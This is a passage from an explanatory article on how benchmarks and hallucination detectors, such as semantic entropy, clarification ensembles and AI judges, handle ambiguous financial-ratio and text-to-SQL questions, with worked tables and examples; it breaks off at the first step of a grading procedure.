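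A question can state the formula and still leave the period unclear. The −$689 million appears under a heading about the third quarter but covers the first three quarters of the year. A model that gave it as third-quarter free cash flow would have the right formula and inputs but would be mislabeling a real figure.

### FinanceBench: definitions inside the question

Benchmark writers can do what Gap did and put the definition in the question. *FINANCEBENCH*, by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, does this in many of its 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies. Annotators extracted up to 18 standard metrics from each annual report, skipping any that were missing or ambiguous. A program then combined the metrics into ratios and generated 7,983 questions from templates.

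One of these questions is about the fixed asset turnover of Activision Blizzard, a video game company. It defines the ratio as "FY2019 revenue / (average PP&E between FY2018 and FY2019)", where PP&E means property, plant and equipment. Revenue was $6,489 million and PP&E fell from $282 million to $253 million, so the answer is 24.26. Without the definition, a model could also have defended 25.65, using closing PP&E, or 23.01, using opening PP&E.

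A formula can still leave its inputs ambiguous. Another question defines the return on assets of AES, a power company, as 2022 net income divided by average total assets. But AES reported a net loss of $505 million for the whole group and $546 million attributable to its own shareholders. Dividing by average assets of $35,663 million gives −1.42% or −1.53%. The question asks for two decimal places, so a model that writes the ratio as a decimal will get −0.01 from the first loss and −0.02 from the second.

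Some FinanceBench questions don't give a formula. One is about how many times AES sold its inventory in 2022. The reference answer, 9.5, is cost of sales divided by closing inventory, whereas using average inventory would give 12.1. Another FinanceBench question about AES in 2022 does use an average balance sheet figure.

The formula doesn't always affect the conclusion. The quick ratio measures whether a company can cover its short-term debts. For 3M, the reference answer is 0.96, calculated by leaving only inventory out of current assets. A stricter formula that counts only cash, marketable securities and receivables gives 0.85. Both results are below 1, the threshold in the reference answer, so either formula would lead a model to conclude that 3M fell short.

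FinanceBench used human graders, who can allow for cases like these. Islam and colleagues tested 16 model setups on 150 questions and labeled all 2,400 replies by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They accepted billions in place of millions, very small rounding errors, and answers that differed from the reference but were still valid. They rejected a right answer if its reasoning contradicted the evidence. Under these rules, a grader could have accepted 12.1 for AES. An automatic grader that had only the reference answer of 9.5 would have rejected 12.1 at any reasonable tolerance, because it is 27% higher.

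The researchers acknowledge that some of their reference answers are "valid but still contestable". They also use "hallucination" for any plausible, well-argued answer that turned out to be wrong, so the term covers arithmetic errors as well as fabrications.

The scores date from November 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 Turbo got 85% right when it had the relevant pages and 19% when it had to search a database of all the filings. Most of its failures in the second setup were refusals rather than fabrications or mismatches.

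### BIRD: a hint with each question

BIRD applies the same idea to databases. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) presents its 12,751 questions about 95 databases. A model has to turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query counts as correct only if it returns the same data as the reference query. When a question depends on knowledge from outside the database, BIRD supplies a hint, which may be a formula, a definition or an explanation of a code.

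| Test accuracy, 2023 | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.8% | 39.3% |
| Claude 2 | 34.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 54.9% |
| People | 72.4% | 93.0% |

The hints raised the scores of both GPT-4 and the human participants by about 20 points, but they removed three quarters of the human errors and less than a third of GPT-4's. Missing information was therefore the main obstacle for people, while GPT-4 still got many questions wrong with the hints.

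Definitions can't explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues report that 70.1% of the questions depend on how the database stores its values (for example, that "C" in a basketball table means a center). Only about a quarter involve a numerical calculation. Knowing what "C" means is more like having a data dictionary than choosing between two formulas.

### When the hint or the reference answer is wrong

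A written definition helps only if it is correct. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found a BIRD question about which state special school has the most students in grades 1 through 12. Its hint equates those grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. A model that follows the hint will rank the schools by K-12 enrollment, and BIRD will mark its answer correct even if another school has more students in grades 1 through 12. Another BIRD formula calculates a patient's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, which overstates the age of someone born in December by a year until their birthday.

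To find such errors, Jin and Zhu ran an AI agent over two benchmarks and had human experts check everything it flagged. The experts then looked for similar errors elsewhere and added errors found in an earlier audit of BIRD.

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions audited | 498 | 121 |
| With at least one error | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |
| Ambiguous question or output format | 78 (15.7%) | 18 (14.9%) |
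| Wrong domain knowledge | 28 (5.6%) | 9 (7.4%) |

The most common errors came from misunderstanding the database. One ambiguous question refers to a "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables each have a diagnosis column, so a model could reasonably pick either. But at least seven of the 18 ambiguous Spider items are about formatting, because the reference query strips out quotation marks and the question doesn't mention this. That leaves at most 11 of 121 questions (9%) with some other ambiguity. Jin and Zhu audited a version from before the Spider team updated its reference queries in October 2025, so the current error rate may be lower.

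Jin and Zhu then took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed the reference query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the hint in 17, with some overlap. When they retested 16 openly available systems, the corrections changed roughly a quarter of the verdicts. On average, 16 answers per system went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong.

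A system called CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh. Another system dropped from fourth to thirteenth even though its score improved slightly. A ranking of 16 systems on 100 questions is fragile because each question is worth one percentage point, so the changes in score are better evidence than the changes in rank.

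Part of CHESS's improvement came from clearer questions. Of its 26 newly correct answers, 14 were on items where the researchers had rewritten the question or hint as well as the reference query. In the other 12, they had corrected only the reference query, and in 11 of those CHESS's original answer matched the corrected version. So at least 11 of its 38 original "errors" were right answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. Many of these cases did not involve definitions. In five of the 12, the reference query had counted duplicates.

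There is less evidence on finance benchmarks. FinQA has more than 8,000 questions that financial experts wrote about company reports. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 model errors on FinQA and attributed 7% to wrong, incomplete or ambiguous questions and reference answers. This is a share of errors, so it can't be compared with the 52.8% for BIRD, which is a share of questions. The 7% may also be too low. The paper classed 84% of the errors as faulty logic, including one where the model gave a signed change and the reference answer gave only the size of the change. If the question didn't specify which to give, that error is a specification mismatch.

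Checks during construction give some idea of how often problems arise. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about financial documents, discarded 159 of 759 draft questions as beyond repair. Of the 600 it kept, 80 needed corrections to the solution code for errors such as wrong formulas, and 36 needed changes to the wording. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) clarified ambiguous questions and corrected wrong answers in four published test sets.

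Another method is to reread the answers that a grader has marked wrong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this before its main test and revised the reference answer whenever the human annotator was wrong. It also rechecked 40 questions about key figures, partly because annotators and models both confuse a division's results with the whole company's. Rereading the answers marked wrong finds reference answers that penalize a correct model, but it misses errors that the annotator and the model share. If both took the division's revenue for the company's, the grader would mark the answer correct and nobody would reread it.

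### FinanceQA: unstated assumptions, one accepted answer

Putting the correct definition in the question makes grading much cleaner but removes part of the task. A model that answers 24.26 for Activision has shown that it can follow a formula, but not that it would notice the need for one if a user typed "What was Activision's fixed asset turnover in 2019?" BIRD's scores without hints don't test this either, because each question still has only one reference query, and a model that happens to guess the expected definition gets full marks.

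Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025) deliberately left some assumptions out of the questions in *FinanceQA*. One question is about the value of Costco's variable lease assets in 2023, which the company's annual report doesn't give. The expected method is to assume that variable leases make up the same share of lease assets as of lease costs. The result is an estimate, and another analyst could reasonably make a different one.

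Of the four models tested on these questions, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each scored 2.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3%. Those percentages would fit one and two correct answers out of 46. The same models scored between 32% and 45% on questions that needed no such assumption.

On unstated assumptions, FinanceQA tests only whether a model makes the same ones as the annotators, because it grades by exact match against one answer. The prompt also told models to "provide a concise answer", which did little to encourage them to explain their assumptions. A score of 2.2% therefore doesn't show how many wrong figures were fabrications, how many were slips and how many rested on a different assumption.

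In FinanceQA, Mateega and colleagues calculate accounts payable days, which measure how long a company takes to pay its suppliers, from the average balance and treat using the closing balance as a naive mistake. They reason that purchases build up over a whole year, so the balance should represent the whole year too. This is a good argument for averaging, but it applies equally to inventory, where FinanceBench's reference answer for AES uses the closing balance. A model that always used the same type of balance would therefore get one of these two calculations wrong.

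They are less firm about adjusted EBITDA, writing that it is typically up to the analyst to decide which adjustments make sense. Yet they still score the answer against a single figure, and all four models failed. Some of the models missed adjustments that the annotators considered necessary. But if the choice belongs to the analyst, a grader needs to see which adjustments the model made before calling its total wrong.

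### AmbiQT and AMBROSIA: an answer for each reading

Some database benchmarks store more than one correct answer, as FinInteract does for pairs of financial figures. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiQT, in which each of about 3,000 questions has two valid queries. In one example, the question is about the capacity of the O2 Arena in London, and the database has separate columns for standing and seated capacity.

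AmbiQT also covers totals that a database already stores. A state's "total rice production" may be a single stored figure, but the models tended to add up a column whenever the question contained the word "total". The same problem arises in finance when a model calculates a figure that the company already reports on another basis.

Most of AmbiQT's ambiguity is less interesting than the arena example, because in 87% of the questions the researchers created the second reading by giving a table or column two similar names. Saparina and Lapata (2024) object in *AMBROSIA* that copying and renaming tables produces unrealistic databases full of duplicate information. If "singer" and "performer" are copies of the same table, both queries also return the same count, so the ambiguity isn't material in the sense that Yadav and colleagues use for mutual funds.

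Bhaskar and colleagues gave each model five attempts per question and found that the attempts rarely included both valid queries. For a question about the names of high school students, the two valid columns were "full_name" and "given_name". An older model, T5-3B, produced five different outputs, of which three used "given_name", two used column names that didn't exist, and none used "full_name".

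AMBROSIA's ambiguity comes from the language of the question. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean the activities all the gyms have in common or a separate list for each gym. Saparina and Lapata hired annotators with SQL experience, who wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions with two or three readings each. The researchers then ran the query for each reading to make sure the results differed. They told the models that questions might be ambiguous and asked for a query for every reading.

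| Model | Clear questions answered correctly | Readings found, ambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions with every reading found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.5% | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 26.7% | 0.5% |

The fall from about 64% to about 30% is close to what one would expect from a model that gives only one reading of each question. The ambiguous questions have 2.3 readings on average, so a model that gave one reading each time, and translated it as accurately as it does a clear question, would find about 28% of the readings. The models could still write the queries about as well as before, but they missed the second reading even after being told to look for one.

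Llama 3 also chose one reading much more often than the other. When it got at least one reading right on questions like the gym example, it chose the separate lists 83.5% of the time. For phrases such as "screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts", it applied the contract to both groups 98.2% of the time. As in FinInteract, the model's score would therefore depend heavily on which reading a benchmark stored.

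These are 2024 models, but the benchmarks are still in use. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) tests on both AMBROSIA and AmbiQT. *ARCS* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, criticizes them for having only one ambiguity per question, using artificial databases and lacking a simulated user who could clarify the meaning. The first criticism matters a lot for financial ratios, because one question can contain several ambiguities. A question about return on equity has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 readings if it doesn't specify fiscal or calendar year, reported or adjusted profit, and opening, average or closing equity.

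Neither benchmark tests competing formulas for a ratio, but such a test would be easy to build. For the company with $120 million of profit, an evaluator could store 15.0%, 13.3% and 12.0% as reference answers, each with its formula. "12.0%, on closing equity" would pass, and "12.0%, on average equity" would fail as a mislabel. "12.0%" with no formula would count as a silent reading. The evaluator could then repeat the question with the formula included to distinguish models that can't do the division from those that don't notice the choice of formula.

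## Detecting fabrication by repeated sampling

Nobody can store an answer for each reading of every question that users ask a chatbot, but some detectors of invented answers don't need a reference answer. They ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the replies as a sign of invention. The reasoning is that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but give different answers when it is guessing. This method can fail on ambiguous questions, because replies that differ can all be correct under different definitions, and a model can also use the wrong definition every time.

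### How semantic entropy works

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tests the best-known detector of this kind. The detector targets "confabulations", which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

The method has three steps. The first is to sample about ten answers to one question, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Next, a language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The last step is to calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

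H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum runs over all the groups. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, and base 2 gives bits. The full method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned it. A simpler version counts the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found it worked about as well.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 79% of the time on average. This statistic, called the AUROC, would be 50% for guessing. Measuring entropy over the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 69%.

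### Four sets of ten answers

Harrow Tools, the invented company, had an operating profit of $60 million under GAAP and $80 million on an adjusted basis. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for Harrow's operating profit ten times, without saying which basis to use.

| Ten replies | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different invented figures | −10 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
| $60 million five times, $80 million five times | −2 × 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 | 1 bit |
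| $93 million (invented) ten times | −1 × log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| $80 million, with no basis stated, ten times | −1 × log₂ 1 | 0 bits |

The method works as intended only for the ten different invented figures. With a threshold below 1 bit, it also flags the split between two correct figures. Raising the threshold would fix that, but the method would then miss a model that alternates between two invented figures, such as $93 million and $47 million. Both splits have the same entropy because entropy depends only on how often each answer occurs. A repeated invented figure passes at any threshold, as does a repeated figure based on one unstated reading of the definition.

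Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't cover consistent errors, and Farquhar repeated the point in a University of Oxford press release (2024). This limit matters a lot for definitions because models often settle on one reading, as in the mutual fund experiments. Even zero entropy doesn't prove that a model always uses the same reading. If a model gives the adjusted figure 95% of the time and the GAAP figure 5% of the time, all ten samples will give the adjusted figure in about 60% of tests.

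The grouping step can also separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave October 1, 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Rounded figures create the same problem, since "$60,922 million" implies "$60.9 billion" but not the reverse. A tolerance would put these figures in one group but, as in grading, could also merge figures based on different definitions.

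The grouping must also account for labels, because a program that compared only the numbers would put a mislabeled $80 million in the same group as a correctly labeled one. If a model gave both the GAAP and the adjusted figure with the right labels every time, its answers would have zero entropy and would rightly pass.

### Fixing the definition and asking again

One remedy is to write each definition into the question and sample again. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, developed a general version of this. One model writes several clarifications of a question, and another answers each clarified version several times. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

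total entropy = entropy due to the choice of reading + average entropy once the reading is fixed

In symbols, this is H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)], where Y is the answer and C is the clarification. The mutual information, I(Y; C), measures how much the clarification narrows down the answer. Researchers call uncertainty from the question "aleatoric" and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge "epistemic".

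An evaluator could ask the model for Harrow's GAAP operating profit ten times and its adjusted operating profit ten times. The table shows five possible results, with figures in millions of dollars and entropy in bits.

| Asked for GAAP | Asked for adjusted | Total | Due to the reading | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 every time | 80 every time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 every time | 80 five times, 93 five times | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
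| 93 five times, 47 five times | 93 five times, 47 five times | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 93 every time | 93 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 93 every time | 110 every time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model might always give the correct GAAP figure, $60 million, but split its answers for the adjusted figure evenly between $80 million and $93 million. If half of its pooled answers use each definition, then half are $60 million, a quarter are $80 million and a quarter are $93 million, so their entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The GAAP answers have no entropy and the adjusted answers have 1 bit, so the average entropy with the definition fixed is 0.5 bits. The other 1 bit comes from the choice of definition.

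The split distinguishes two cases that semantic entropy alone can't. A model that has learned both figures and a model that alternates between two invented ones each have a total entropy of 1 bit. Naming the definition removes all of the first model's uncertainty but none of the second's.

Sampling again with clarified questions also reveals when a model has used the same interpretation every time without stating it. For example, a model might answer $80 million all ten times it is asked the original question, but $60 million when asked for GAAP profit. The answers to the original question have zero entropy, while those to the clarified questions have 1 bit, which comes from the difference in interpretation.

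Repeated sampling doesn't detect a fabricated figure that the model gives every time. A model that always answers $93 million under both definitions has zero entropy throughout, although an evaluator who knows that the two figures should differ would have reason for suspicion. A model that consistently gives one fabricated figure for each definition, such as $93 million and $110 million, gets the same scores as a model that consistently gives the correct ones. Only a check against Harrow's accounts would tell them apart.

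### How well clarification works

Hou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect ambiguous questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer 200 questions from AmbigQA, and they also built a set of tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would again score 50%.

| Method | AmbigQA | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
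| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Clarifications written by a model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Clarifications taken from the dataset | 89.8% | 96.7% |

The quality of the clarifications made about as much difference on AmbigQA as the method did. The 89.8% is probably an overestimate, because AmbigQA's annotators wrote out separate readings only for questions they had already judged ambiguous. Still, the method may work better in finance than in general knowledge, since an evaluator can list the usual alternatives (fiscal or calendar year, GAAP or adjusted) in advance. However, the number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of readings. At ten samples per reading, a question about return on equity with twelve readings would need 120 answers.

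*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk in letting a model reword the question. The model has to interpret the question to rephrase it, so its versions may all share one reading, which removes the ambiguity before anyone measures it. Clarifications that spell out different readings are less vulnerable to this than paraphrases, but a list that covers fiscal and calendar years and omits adjusted profit would still miss part of the ambiguity.

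Chen and colleagues instead make small mechanical edits to the question, such as swapping in a synonym or changing "when" to "at what time", and measure how much the answers vary. Their AUROCs on text questions ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, a modest gain over semantic entropy's 0.49 to 0.56. Synonyms are also risky in finance. Some companies use "operating earnings" for an adjusted figure, so swapping in that term could change the definition.

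### Other tests on ambiguous questions

The earlier paper *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* appears to show that repeated sampling copes well with ambiguity. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM model write out an interpretation of each question and then answer it. They measured confidence by how many of ten sampled answers matched the model's main answer. On clear questions, this measure predicted correct answers about as well as the probability the model gave its own answer (AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.843). On AmbigQA, it predicted them much better than that probability did (0.821 against 0.731).

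Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted reading of the question. If a model assumed one of those readings without saying so and gave the same answer ten times, the answer would therefore count as confident and correct, whatever the user meant. They also tried a stricter rule that compared the answer with the interpretation the model had written, and the AUROC barely changed (0.812). Neither rule tests whether the model picked the user's reading. Their best method for predicting which questions were ambiguous was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common label. Agreement among samples can thus help a system decide whether its answer is defensible, but it is little help in deciding whether to ask the user for a definition.

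For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions: one clear, one with several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one with key information removed. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored each measure by how well it ranked good answers above bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the clear questions and 0.444 when the researchers mixed in the vague ones. The other 15 measures also scored lower on the mixed set.

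Questions with several valid answers made the models look too uncertain, as in Harrow's even split between $60 million and $80 million. Questions that lacked necessary information made them look too certain, because they usually picked one interpretation and stuck to it. However, Goloburda and colleagues gave credit on vague questions only for asking the user to clarify, so a model that chose a sensible interpretation and stated it would have scored zero.

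*MAQA* (2024) found that ambiguous questions hurt uncertainty measures less than questions with several valid answers did. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still ask for a single answer. This fits with models settling on one reading, but it is only partly reassuring, because a measure can score well on such questions without detecting their other readings.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that the spread of a model's answers can't by itself separate ambiguity from ignorance. Any spread can be exactly right or badly wrong, depending on what the true answers are. For example, an even split between two figures is exactly right if both are equally valid, but badly wrong if only a third figure is correct. This is why Hou and colleagues had to change the question to learn more.

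Tomov and colleagues' experiments show the same weakness. Semantic entropy ranked the models' errors correctly 73% to 91% of the time on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions have single answers, but only 52% to 67% of the time on two sets of questions with several valid answers. No clarification could settle those questions, such as one asking for a component of the fire triangle, so these percentages don't apply directly to questions about GAAP and adjusted profit. The proof still applies, because it covers any method that uses only the spread of the answers.

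Knowing that a question is ambiguous would help even if the evaluator didn't know all its readings. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions. On standard datasets, ambiguity information improved some measures by more than 10 points. These points are on the same kind of ranking score that Goloburda and colleagues used, multiplied by 100. Ambiguity information also helped on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

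Those labels are hard to get. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.54, close to what Hou et al. and Chen et al. found with other models. Detection based on the model's internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.73, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labeled training questions.

Most of these results concern general knowledge, and those for numeric answers come from math word problems, which usually have one meaning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 88.2%, and Hou and colleagues' method scored 89.7%. Neither score measures how well the methods handle two definitions of profit. The closest example in Hou and colleagues' paper is a question about the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. Their method correctly attributed most of the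 model's uncertainty to the question's ambiguity.

### Changing the prompt instead of the question

Evaluators can also vary how they present a question without changing its meaning. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, did this with 16 models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

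On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the questions right, and reordering the options hardly changed either score. But the reordering changed at least one answer on 61% of the questions for the Llama 2 model and 31% for the Llama 3 model. An ordinary hallucination score would treat the two as equals, although one was guessing far more often. (Ganesh and colleagues call these percentages "ambiguity", but they measure unstable answers, not unclear questions.)

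Ganesh and colleagues then tested four hallucination detectors on three of the benchmarks. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark combinations, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. They conclude that such detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. Their test compares averages, so it could miss some ability to detect errors, and the models they tested are old. But the result matches the Harrow example, where a wrong figure passes the repeated-sampling check because it is stable.

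Letting a model look up documents made its answers more accurate overall but gave them another reason to differ. Small changes in a question's wording made the search tool retrieve different documents, and some errors that had been consistent became inconsistent. In finance, one wording might retrieve a press release with adjusted profit and another an annual report with GAAP profit. The answers would then differ even if the model copied each figure correctly, and a detector based on repeated sampling would flag possible fabrication.

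## Sorting wrong figures into fabrication and mismatch

Repeated sampling can show that a model's figure is unstable, but not what the figure measures. To separate fabrications from mismatches, a checker needs to know how the question can be interpreted, what each number in the source measures, and how the answer describes its number. Most automatic checks lack at least some of this information.

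### What AI judges caught and missed

Yadav and colleagues tested how much of this an AI judge needs. They reused 162 answers from their first mutual fund experiment, in which three older models had often received a single figure under a vague field name. Of these, 96 were wrong (44 mislabels and 52 silent readings), and 61 were acceptable because they were right, flagged the problem or asked the user. The other five confused dates.

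The main judge was GPT-6.1 Sol. In some conditions, the researchers told it which reading the user intended. They also varied whether it saw the data behind the answer and a data dictionary explaining what each field measured. They wrote the dictionary from the source records without reference to the questions.

| Told the intended reading | Shown with the question | Mislabels named (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
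|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

When the judge was shown the data without the dictionary, it passed 43 wrong answers instead of 18, and nearly all of the increase came from vague questions. It may have been more likely to accept an answer after finding the same number in the data. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is tentative.

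The dictionary made a much larger difference. When the judge also had the intended reading, it identified 40 of the 44 mislabels and passed none of the wrong answers. But it rejected 23 of the 61 acceptable answers, or 38%.

A judge in a real product doesn't know what the user meant. Without the intended reading, GPT-6.1 Sol still identified 40 of the 44 mislabels and rated all 44 as wrong, but it passed 42 of the 52 silent readings. It passed them because it was told to decide whether each answer addressed the question as asked, and a silent reading of a vague question does. Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring a stated interpretation or giving the judge a reference answer for each reading, but they tested neither.

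Even in this condition, the judge rejected 17 acceptable answers (28%) along with 54 wrong ones. About one in four of those rejections was a mistake, a high rate for a system that filters the answers users see.

A much smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern at a lower level. When it wasn't given the intended reading, it named 7 mislabels without the dictionary and 24 with it, but even with the dictionary it passed 43 of the 70 wrong answers to vague questions. Both judges had an accurate dictionary, which an evaluator working with someone else's data may not have.

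### Why a support check passes a real figure

A support check, which compares an answer with the evidence, passes a silent reading because it is true and supported. The check can also pass a mislabel, because the number is in the evidence and only its name is false. For example, if a record contains "growth: 84955", a model can call the number a net inflow without contradicting anything in the record.

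In some exploratory runs, Yadav and colleagues used a simple automatic check that tested whether every percentage in an answer appeared in a tool's output. The tool had given only lump-sum returns, and 35 answers misled users who were investing monthly. The check passed 31 of those 35 answers.

Support checks are better suited to figures that don't appear in the evidence, but they are less reliable when an invented figure is close to a real one. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that splits financial answers into single claims and checks each against the source. On 50 claims with invented values within 5% of the truth, the system caught 71.4%. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% of such values but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

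Restated figures caused 31% of *FinGround*'s false alarms. The evidence contained both the original and the restated value, and the support check flagged the difference between these two official versions as a hallucination.

### How the definition of hallucination changes the count

Even a careful judge needs a definition of "hallucination", and the choice of definition can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two definitions on the same 900 answers. Three small models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions from three standard datasets. One person labeled all the answers, and a second independently labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%.

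Under "reference faithfulness", an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under "factual correctness", it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable detail is false. Suppose the reference answer for the color of a clear sky is "blue" and a model answers "blue, or more exactly cerulean". The extra detail makes the answer a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

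The human annotators used factual correctness. The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini each definition in a short prompt and in a longer one with a decision tree.

| Definition and prompt | Answers labeled as hallucinations | Disagreements with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness, short | 654 (73%) | 279 |
| Reference faithfulness, long | 703 (78%) | 332 |
| Factual correctness, short | 394 (44%) | 127 |
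| Factual correctness, long | 397 (44%) | 116 |
| Human annotator | 401 (45%) | – |

Switching the definition changed 30% of the labels with the short prompt and 34% with the long one. Switching from the short prompt to the long one changed only 4% of them under factual correctness and 10% under reference faithfulness. Two reports could therefore give these models hallucination rates of 73% and 44% for the same answers.

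Judges also differed in how literally they applied the stricter definition. The human annotator had accepted 147 of the 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. With the main faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 144 of those 147 as hallucinations, while Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 28. With the factual-correctness prompt, they labeled 40 and 24, respectively.

Under either definition, an answer can count as a hallucination just because it uses a different reading from the reference. Suppose the reference for Harrow Tools' operating profit is "$60 million" and a model gives the adjusted figure, "$80 million". The answer fails the faithfulness test because the reference doesn't support it. It also fails the factual test because, under the prompt, the judge must label an answer a hallucination if its core value conflicts with the reference. The judge has no reason to check whether $80 million is correct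 on another basis.

A GAAP profit of $60 million doesn't logically contradict an adjusted profit of $80 million, because these are different quantities. But Valjakka and colleagues treat direct conflict with the reference as contradiction, and a reference containing only "$60 million" doesn't specify which profit that is. Storing "GAAP operating profit, fiscal 2025" with the figure would help a judge accept a correctly labeled adjusted figure. This follows from the study's rules, but the study didn't test ambiguous financial questions.

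Judges sometimes break such rules for good reason. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the reference answer to "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" named the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. A model instead answered that the two characters have no names. The AI judge accepted this answer despite the reference, and the researchers counted that as the judge's only error in 30 checked cases. They also acknowledge that the answer is hard to fault, since it made its interpretation clear and used the more obvious one.

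Testing an AI judge against human labels can hide this problem, because a judge that penalizes every alternative reading will look accurate if the human labelers did the same. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when several ratings can be correct, reducing them to one "gold" label can affect which judge an evaluator selects.

One remedy is to grade ambiguous questions with a separate prompt. Goloburda and colleagues did this, and their AI judge agreed with a human annotator on every ambiguous question in the sample they checked. But the judge mainly had to decide whether a model had committed to an answer, which is easier than deciding whether a figure matches its label.

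### Giving the judge more context

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues tested how knowing more about the user affects judges' choice of the better of two models' answers. They took 1,881 underspecified queries from existing benchmarks and added follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure.

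In one comparison, the models answered without the context and only the judges saw it. Among AI judges, the winner still changed, as GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 39% to 54% and Gemini's fell from 53% to 46%. Agreement among the AI judges also rose, from 68% to 78%.

Human judges barely changed their verdicts in the same comparison. GPT-4o's win rate went from 40% to 41%, and Gemini stayed ahead. The human test used only 100 queries for each pair of models, but the result suggests that AI judges respond more strongly to an explicit list of requirements than humans do.

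This study is only indirect evidence about financial definitions. Its judges chose the answer they preferred instead of checking a number, and fewer than 2% of the queries in the original sample had several meanings. Most were open-ended. The mutual fund test gives more direct evidence. When the data dictionary was available, telling GPT-6.1 Sol the intended reading reduced the number of wrong answers it passed from 42 to zero.

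### A procedure for sorting wrong figures

The following procedure combines these lessons. None of the studies above tested all of it, although Yadav and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a computed reference for every admissible reading.

1. List the admissible readings before looking at any answers.
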